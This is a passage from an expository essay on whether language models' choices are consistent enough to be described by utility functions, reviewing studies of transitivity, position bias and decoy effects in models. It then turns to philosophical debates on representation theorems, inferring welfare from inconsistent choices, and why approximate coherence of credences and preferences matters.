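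Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several orderings. In their mixture, which is also a random utility model in the broader sense, the language model draws one ordering at random for each choice and then follows the Bradley-Terry model for that ordering, with some chance of a coin flip instead. The mixture often predicted held-back choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model did. The researchers counted the orderings with a measure that equals 2 when two orderings are equally common and is closer to 1 when one of them dominates. The measure was 1.00 in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and as high as 4.89 in the others.

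The results on factual questions suggest that these orderings are not rival sets of values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took an effective 4.86 orderings, even though only one order is correct. The model may have used different cues for different guesses. The exact numbers are also uncertain near the top of the range, because in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

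Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested directly whether mixtures of rankings were possible. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, with one example for each of seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. They used six sets of examples, each in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the answer probabilities directly.

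The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 60% of these sets, but the choice probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings in only 22%. The second figure can be lower because majority choices can form a ranking even when the probabilities violate the triangle inequality, as with the second adviser's choices of meeting place. The 22% includes only exact fits, so it does not conflict with the finding that a mixture often predicts better than a single ranking.

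Presenting the same two violations in the opposite order also changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests, and their rankings were nearly identical.

Averaging can create consistency because cycles in opposite directions cancel out, as with the person whose cyclic preferences were reversed in some rounds. Pooling the two presentation orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, is still a sensible way to remove position bias, but the pooled answers may describe preferences that the model does not show in either order.

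### Better versions and irrelevant details

Another way to test a fitted ranking is to improve one of the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For an outcome about protecting wildlife, for instance, the versions might range from a token measure to complete protection. They tested 16 language model configurations, some of which could reason step by step before answering.

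When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They then compared each of the seven versions with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same unrelated outcome. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this standard. In the rest, the models chose a better version less often than a worse one at least once, though most of these drops were small compared with the overall rise.

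Reasoning raised the score for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 41.3% to 58.6% for the standard model. Size mattered less, since the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard model with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale.

However, a model can also pass the test by ignoring the improvements. If it always picks the unrelated outcome, the rate at which it chooses the improving one never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices also changed least as the versions improved. A separate test detected a rising trend in only 58% of its sequences, the lowest share of any configuration. For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the score but made rising trends less common. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from firmer choices that no longer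 depend on which version is offered.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested whether irrelevant changes affect choices between investments. Twelve language models chose between portfolios with stated average returns and levels of risk. All twelve consistently favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. After the researchers corrected for position bias, eleven models had transitive preferences in at least 95.7% of the triads that could reveal a cycle. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had transitive preferences in 85.7%.

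The models did much worse when the researchers changed only the presentation. They should have picked each of two identical portfolios, labelled A and B, half the time, but nine of the twelve models each picked one label more than 95% of the time. These nine scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means an even split and 0 means always picking the same label.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. If every utility function in a random utility model ranks the third portfolio last, adding it cannot change how often the model picks either of the others. But the odds between the first two shifted for every language model. On a scale where 1 means no shift and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and five language models scored below 0.5. A utility function fitted to choices between pairs may therefore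 rank the portfolios correctly and still give the wrong probabilities when there are three to choose from.

### Accuracy within and across question types

An accuracy of 94.4% on held-back choices is compatible with large disagreements across question types, because the held-back choices come from the same type of question as the choices used for the fit. If a language model had one utility function for choosing and a different one for pricing, the first would predict new choices perfectly but give no information about its prices. People's choices and prices conflict in a similar way. A second reason, from the coin-flipping example, is that most held-back pairs are easy, whereas a comparison with a slightly better version of an option, or a request for an exact price, tests fine differences that a ranking can get wrong with little loss of accuracy.

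Researchers who combine many kinds of questions should first check that the answers agree. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates one shared utility function from fifteen different choice tests. The method converts all sums of money to a common scale and treats departures from the function as noise. If answers shift systematically from one test to another, the estimate will be a compromise that depends on which tests the researchers included. They could detect this by fitting the function to some of the tests and using it to predict the answers to the others.

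None of these studies shows that language models are less consistent than people, because none repeatedly asked individual people the same questions. Chawla and colleagues needed an effective 2.57 orderings to account for human answers to the runaway car questions, but those answers came from many people, who may have disagreed with one another. An earlier study, whose design Wasson and colleagues followed, found that people's moral judgements were transitive, but it pooled answers across examples. Four of the five language models also passed the transitivity test when the researchers pooled the models' answers. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people the questions they gave the models, since people are also known to give different prices when the wording changes.

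The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Ford and colleagues tested in July 2026. Their misfit for hotels was about 19% to 20% of the price, compared with 23% to 45% for the other three models in the study. But their answers to the two types of question still disagreed significantly in 77% to 85% of comparisons, more often than GPT-OSS's or Qwen's did. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the more capable models released since then will be more consistent.

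## What a close fit says about an agent's beliefs, desires and welfare

A utility function that predicts all of someone's choices may reveal little about why she makes them. Suppose a shopper buys a herbal remedy every week, as long as it costs less than $20. A utility function can predict her purchases perfectly, whether she buys the remedy because she believes it prevents colds or because she likes the taste. And if it doesn't prevent colds, buying it may not be good for her. We therefore need separate evidence that a function predicts someone's choices, that it describes her actual beliefs and desires, and that it shows what is good for her.

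### Representation and reality

Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Many philosophers have used theorems like this to explain what desires and degrees of belief, or credences, are. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that such a theorem shows only how we can represent someone. We can also represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, even though it isn't human.

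They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences between actions the same. He is now confident that one plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before. These still fit all his choices, but they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

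Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem does not rule out this state, and that ruling it out requires an extra psychological assumption, that preferences have to follow from beliefs and desires. People's choices also conflict with their beliefs in more ordinary cases. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. Many would also drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. An economist could explain this by saying that they enjoy a bargain more when it is a large part of the price, but if every impulse and bias counts as part of a person's utility, it becomes trivial that she maximises it.

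A more cautious position, which Meacham and Weisberg call the approximate representation view, is that typical people's preferences approximately satisfy the axioms, and that the probabilities and utilities that fit nearby consistent preferences approximate people's real credences and desires. Frank Ramsey, who devised the first theorem of this kind in the 1920s, already thought that too much precision would be misplaced here. He did not work out all the theorem's details, and Bradley (2004) reports in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that he thought working them out would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two.

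The approximate view is compatible with people sometimes violating the axioms. It also makes sense of advice, since someone who only approximately maximises expected utility can try to do better. But its claim about beliefs and desires does not follow from its claim about preferences, as Holmes shows. The preferences near a person's actual ones can also differ from one another. For example, the stamp collector's cycle is one reversal away from three different rankings.

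Meacham and Weisberg object that the view is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough. They think it is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes people better, and prospect theory and several of its relatives do. The experiment where people stated what gambles were worth to them supports this, since prospect theory predicted their average answers much better than expected utility did.

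However, this is a strict standard. Engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics, although relativity is more accurate. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, adds that most of the more accurate theories closely resemble expected utility theory. They still multiply something like a credence by a utility, add up the results, and predict that people choose the option with the highest total. Their success shows that people do not maximise expected utility exactly, but people may still resemble agents who do.

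Meacham and Weisberg also object that the approximate view gives up what made the theorems attractive. Philosophers wanted precise definitions of credence and desire to replace vague everyday notions, and a rough match does not provide them. Experiments suggest that expected utility theory is wrong where it goes beyond common sense, as in the claim that the amount people will stake rises in proportion to their credence. The parts that are roughly right, such as the claim that people stake more when they are more confident, were already common knowledge.

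This is a serious problem for defining belief, but less so for measuring it. If a person's bets suggest that her credence in rain is about 0.7, we learn more than that she would bet more if she were more confident. Whether the number measures her belief depends on whether her bets follow from what she believes.

### A theorem for irrational people

Elliott agrees that existing theorems apply only to unrealistically rational people, and tries to prove one that applies to the rest of us. His axioms concern only a fragment of someone's preferences, namely those over prizes and over bets with two possible outcomes. She can violate expected utility everywhere else. The method, which builds on Ramsey's, works in three steps:

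1. Find an even chance. If she doesn't care whether she gets the better of two prizes when a claim is true or when it is false, her credence in the claim is 1/2.
2. Use even chances to compare utilities. If an even chance of A or D is as good to her as an even chance of B or C, then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D.
3. Use the utilities to measure other credences. If two prizes have utilities of 100 and 0, and a bet that pays the better one if it rains has a utility of 75, her credence in rain is 0.75.

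The general formula for the last step is

credence = (utility of the bet − utility of the prize if the claim is false) / (utility of the prize if it is true − utility of the prize if it is false).

Credences measured this way can violate the laws of probability. Someone might have a credence of 0.75 that it will rain but only 0.25 that it will rain or snow, although rain or snow cannot be less likely than rain. She might also be less than certain of a logical truth she hasn't recognised as one.

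However, the theorem cannot assign someone a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, because the two credences always add up to 1. For example, a bet that pays 100 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry is also a bet on dry weather that pays 0 if it stays dry and 100 if it rains. If the bet's utility is 60, the formula gives a credence of 60/100 = 0.6 in rain and (60 − 100)/(0 − 100) = 0.4 in dry weather.

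Suppose someone really has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather, and values a bet by multiplying each prize by the matching credence. Winning 100 if it rains and winning 100 if it stays dry are then each worth 60 to her. Because she is indifferent between these bets, the first step of Elliott's method would give her a credence of 1/2 in rain. But if winning 100 on a coin toss is worth only 50 to her, she violates an axiom that requires all even-chance bets with the same prizes to be equally good, so the theorem does not apply to her.

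The axiom that Elliott considers least plausible requires a person's bets on a claim to imply the same credence whatever the prizes are. Without it, the theorem gives a range for the credence instead of a single number. Suppose someone makes two bets on rain with different pairs of prizes. The utility of the first bet is halfway between the utilities of its prizes, but the utility of the second is only a quarter of the way from the worse prize to the better. If she makes no other bets on rain, her range is 1/4 to 1/2. Elliott interprets this range as a limit on where her credence probably lies, assuming that she values bets at roughly their expected utility.

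He also argues that much of the evidence against expected utility does not apply to such simple bets. The Allais paradox, for instance, requires a gamble with three outcomes. But Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problems use only two, and people's choices in them violate expected utility if their credences match the stated chances.

Elliott's theorem can accommodate these choices by changing the credences. Let $4,000 have a utility of 1, $3,000 a utility of 0.8 and nothing a utility of 0. Suppose a participant's credences in winning are 0.75, 0.29 and 0.25 when the stated chances are 80%, 25% and 20%. She then prefers the sure $3,000 (worth 0.8) to the 80% chance of $4,000 (0.75), but the 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25) to the 25% chance of $3,000 (0.232). These are the usual choices. But the experimenter told her the chances, and if she believes them, the fitted credences describe how much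 weight she gives to each chance, not what she believes. Elliott tries to avoid this problem by assuming that the person is neutral towards risk, or by asking what she would prefer if she were, but an experimenter can't observe those hypothetical preferences.

Elliott does not expect preferences alone to reveal everything about a person's credences. A researcher must already know which claims the person has credences about, and credences also respond to perception and reasoning. Evidence of those responses could reveal the change in Holmes, because different events would now surprise him even if he acted as before.

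### Rationality as an idealisation

A researcher can also assume that people are coherent in order to interpret them. *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* (Lee, 2010) distinguishes two versions of this idea that the philosopher Donald Davidson held. In the 1950s, Davidson and Patrick Suppes ran experiments on how people choose under uncertainty. If they had known someone's beliefs, they could have inferred her values from her choices, and vice versa. To infer both from choices alone, they used Ramsey's method and assumed that people have stable, transitive preferences and maximise expected utility. Lee compares this to ignoring friction in physics. It is a deliberate simplification that makes measurement possible, and researchers can correct it if the results don't fit.

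Davidson also ran an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith in which people's choices became steadily more consistent, although they received no rewards or feedback. After six sessions, all the participants were close to perfectly consistent. When the researchers assumed that each person really preferred whichever option she had chosen most often over all the trials, almost no inconsistencies remained. Davidson thought people apparently had consistent values from the start and gradually became better at acting on them.

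The results do not rule out that people formed their preferences by choosing. Suppose someone chose at random in the first two sessions and then settled on a ranking for the other four. Her most frequent choices over all six would almost certainly match that ranking, even though she had no preferences at the start. Davidson noted that making choices affects later choices. He could not find a formal theory that explained the results, and gave up experimental psychology.

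In his later work, Davidson treated coherence as a condition for having beliefs and desires at all. He compared attributing preferences to measuring weight. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would convince us that "heavier than" is not transitive, and he did not think we could say what would convince us that someone, at one moment, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On this view, finding that people are roughly coherent is not an empirical discovery, because a researcher could not attribute preferences to them if they weren't.

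But we can understand some cyclic preferences. Someone who always picks whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle for some sets of lotteries, yet her rule is clear. Her case is compatible with the weaker claim that we can interpret only people who are mostly coherent, since her beliefs about the payments may be faultless. Davidson allowed for some irrationality by dividing the mind into parts, each more coherent than the whole. Lee prefers the earlier approach, in which the assumption of rationality remains open to correction. That approach also suits economists' measures of inconsistency, which would be of little use if people were consistent by definition.

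### Rival descriptions of the same choices

Even perfectly consistent preferences fit more than one description of a person's mind. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that if a person's preferences maximise expected utility, we can replace her probabilities with other numbers and change how they combine with utilities, without changing any preference. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, illustrates this by replacing every probability p with c = 9p + 1. Each outcome then contributes c × u − u to the value of an option, instead of p × u.

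For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and considers a bet that gives her a utility of 100 if it rains and 20 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. The new numbers are 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather, and the new rule gives

(6.4 × 100 − 100) + (4.6 × 20 − 20) = 612,

which is 9 × 68. The new rule multiplies the value of every option by nine, so it ranks them in the same order. Yet the new numbers are not probabilities, since they are greater than 1 and add up to 11.

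The draft argues that this difference is only one of notation, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Other rival descriptions differ on what the person thinks. Suppose an ice-cream seller bets on the weather as if his credence in rain were 0.6 and a dollar were worth the same to him in any weather. He would make the same bets if his credence in rain were 0.5 but a dollar were worth 1.2 to him when it rains, because he sells little then, and 0.8 when it is dry. In both cases, a dollar he gets only if it rains adds 0.6 to the value of a bet, and a dollar he gets only if it is dry adds 0.4. Savage's theorem gives a credence of 0.6 only because it assumes that the value of a prize does not depend on the weather. To find out which description is right, we would have to look beyond his bets, such as by asking him whether he expects rain.

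Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, extends the worry to theories of how people approximate rationality. Suppose a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but orders the Xi'an noodles after noticing that the menu offers Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles. No single ranking fits both her original preference and her order. Andrew Howes and colleagues explained such reversals in 2016 by supposing that people have a fixed ranking but can observe it only imperfectly. On their account, the diner sees that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than a similar dish and infers that they are quite good.

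On another view, adapted from Thomas Icard's work on credences, her preferences are her tendencies to favour one dish or another when she considers a menu, and she has no ranking hidden inside her. Similarly, balls falling through the pegs of a Galton board form a bell curve at the bottom, although no part of the board contains a copy of that curve.

Aronowitz uses the same mathematics for both explanations, so they predict the same choices from every menu. If the diner has a hidden ranking, her preferences are consistent, but she sometimes chooses against them. Her choices always match her preferences if those preferences are tendencies, but the tendencies do not form a consistent ranking.

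Aronowitz objects to choosing whichever description is closer to the ideal of a rational agent, because there is no obvious way to weigh consistent preferences against choices that match one's preferences. Even if there were, favouring the more rational description would be a bias when the question is how rational people are. Brain scans do not easily settle the question either, because decision theory does not specify what a preference would look like in a brain. Aronowitz thinks simplicity favours a hidden ranking when someone's choices are almost perfectly consistent, and a tendency when they vary a great deal. A very close fit is therefore some evidence of an underlying ranking, but most people's choices probably fall between these extremes.

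### From choices to welfare

Whether the diner has an underlying ranking also matters to anyone who wants to help her. If she has one, an adviser can try to discover it and correct her mistakes, but without one it is less clear what would count as a mistake.

Apesteguia and Ballester propose the swaps ranking, which needs the fewest swaps to fit a person's choices, as a guide to her welfare. The size of the misfit shows how far to trust the ranking. When it is large, they suggest drawing conclusions only about the options over which her choices conflict less, or using a specific model of how she makes mistakes.

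In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule than judging welfare by the best-fitting utility function. Their rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The two approaches can contradict each other.

In the earlier example of 100 choices, someone chose X over Y and Y over Z 45 times each, but also chose Y from all three options 5 times and Z over X 5 times. The swaps ranking puts X first, then Y, then Z. Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts Z above X, because she never chose X when Z was available. It also puts Y above Z, but does not rank X against Y, since she chose each at least once when the other was available. From all three options, the swaps ranking would recommend X, while Bernheim and Rangel's rule would favour Y. If the ten choices she made when both X and Z were available were slips, X is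 the better recommendation. But if the presence of Z draws her attention to a real fault in X, those ten choices are more informative than the other 90.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is safer when people overlook some of their options. The swaps ranking puts the wrong dish first for the diner who often misses her favourite on the back of the menu. Bernheim and Rangel's more cautious rule leaves the two dishes unranked because she sometimes orders each. But this caution also makes the rule very sensitive to random error. If someone chooses A over B 999 times and B over A once, the rule no longer ranks A and B. Collecting more data can therefore make the rule less informative, unless the researcher can identify and remove the errors.

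Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the wider practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. They call this preference purification. In their view, it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. Economists who rely on this picture assume that the inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks.

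Suppose a customer takes cake when the cafeteria displays cake first, and fruit when it displays fruit first. She may know exactly how healthy each is and have perfect self-control, but feel like eating whichever she sees first. In that case she has made no error in reasoning, so correcting her reasoning would not give her a consistent preference.

Fitting the closest ranking to her choices would not solve this problem. If the cafeteria displays cake first on four days out of five, she takes cake 80% of the time, and the closest ranking puts cake above fruit. The ranking reverses if the manager displays fruit first that often instead. A manager who used this ranking to decide how to arrange the food would therefore always conclude that the existing arrangement was right. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave cake and fruit unranked.

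*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can ask what someone's preferences would be if they were coherent, without claiming that an inner agent already has those preferences. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology. But the cafeteria could not use coherence alone to decide which preference to respect, because always preferring cake is as coherent as always preferring fruit.

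Respecting people's choices is appealing even without assuming an inner agent, because it expresses humility about other people's interests, as Thoma (2020) notes. Fitting a ranking gives up some of this humility, because the economist overrules every choice that the ranking contradicts. Bernheim and Rangel's rule never ranks an option the person rejected above the one she chose instead, but it still assumes that what she consistently chooses is good for her. That assumption may be false for the shopper who buys a useless remedy.

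The case for overruling a choice is stronger if the person comes to regard it as a mistake. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their preference reversals eventually changed an answer, but two refused. When a student changed an answer, an adviser has at least some basis for calling one of the answers an error, although the interviewer may have created a new preference instead of uncovering an old one. Following a fitted ranking for the two who refused would mean overruling a choice that they still endorsed after hearing the objections.

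### Whether it is better to be closer to coherence

Even if there is no hidden ranking to discover, someone might have good reason to become more consistent. Philosophers have studied the reasons for consistency most precisely for credences, or degrees of belief, which are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1.

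An agent might have a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. If she buys and sells bets at prices that match her credences, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. She spends $1.20 on the pair, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

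Her credences are also less accurate than they could be. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between credences and truth values, which are 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the claim is true, her score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is the same if the claim is false. With a credence of 0.5 in both the claim and its negation, her score would be 0.50 either way. Lower scores are better, so this change is guaranteed to make her credences more accurate.

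| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if true | Inaccuracy if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $0 | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Moving even halfway to coherence, to 0.55 and 0.55, halves her sure loss and improves her accuracy whether or not the claim is true. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020) that gains like these explain why people who cannot be perfectly coherent should still try to come closer.

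But not every step towards coherence guarantees both benefits. If she keeps her credence of 0.6 in the claim and lowers the other to 0.4, she becomes perfectly coherent and avoids the sure loss, but her credences become much less accurate if the claim is false. So whether moving closer to coherence helps depends on how she does it and how we measure closeness. Glauber De Bona and Staffel showed in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that some ways of reducing incoherence both improve accuracy and reduce vulnerability to Dutch books. In this example, lowering both credences equally does this.

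The guaranteed gain in accuracy can be small compared with what she could gain by considering her evidence. Suppose the evidence makes the claim 90% likely. If she lowers both credences from 0.6 to 0.5, her inaccuracy falls from 0.52 to 0.50. If she instead keeps 0.6 for the claim and lowers the credence in its negation to 0.4, her expected inaccuracy is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.36. The second change is better given what she knows, although it makes her less accurate if the claim is false. So she should not necessarily adopt the nearest coherent credences.

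Only part of this argument carries over to preferences. The stamp collector can protect herself from the money pump by reversing any one of her three preferences, just as a person with incoherent credences can avoid a Dutch book by revising them. But each reversal gives her a different ranking. A claim about the weather is true or false whatever she believes, so we can score her credences against the facts. No such fact could make one of the three rankings more accurate than the others, unless she has an underlying ranking of the stamps or some of them are better for her.
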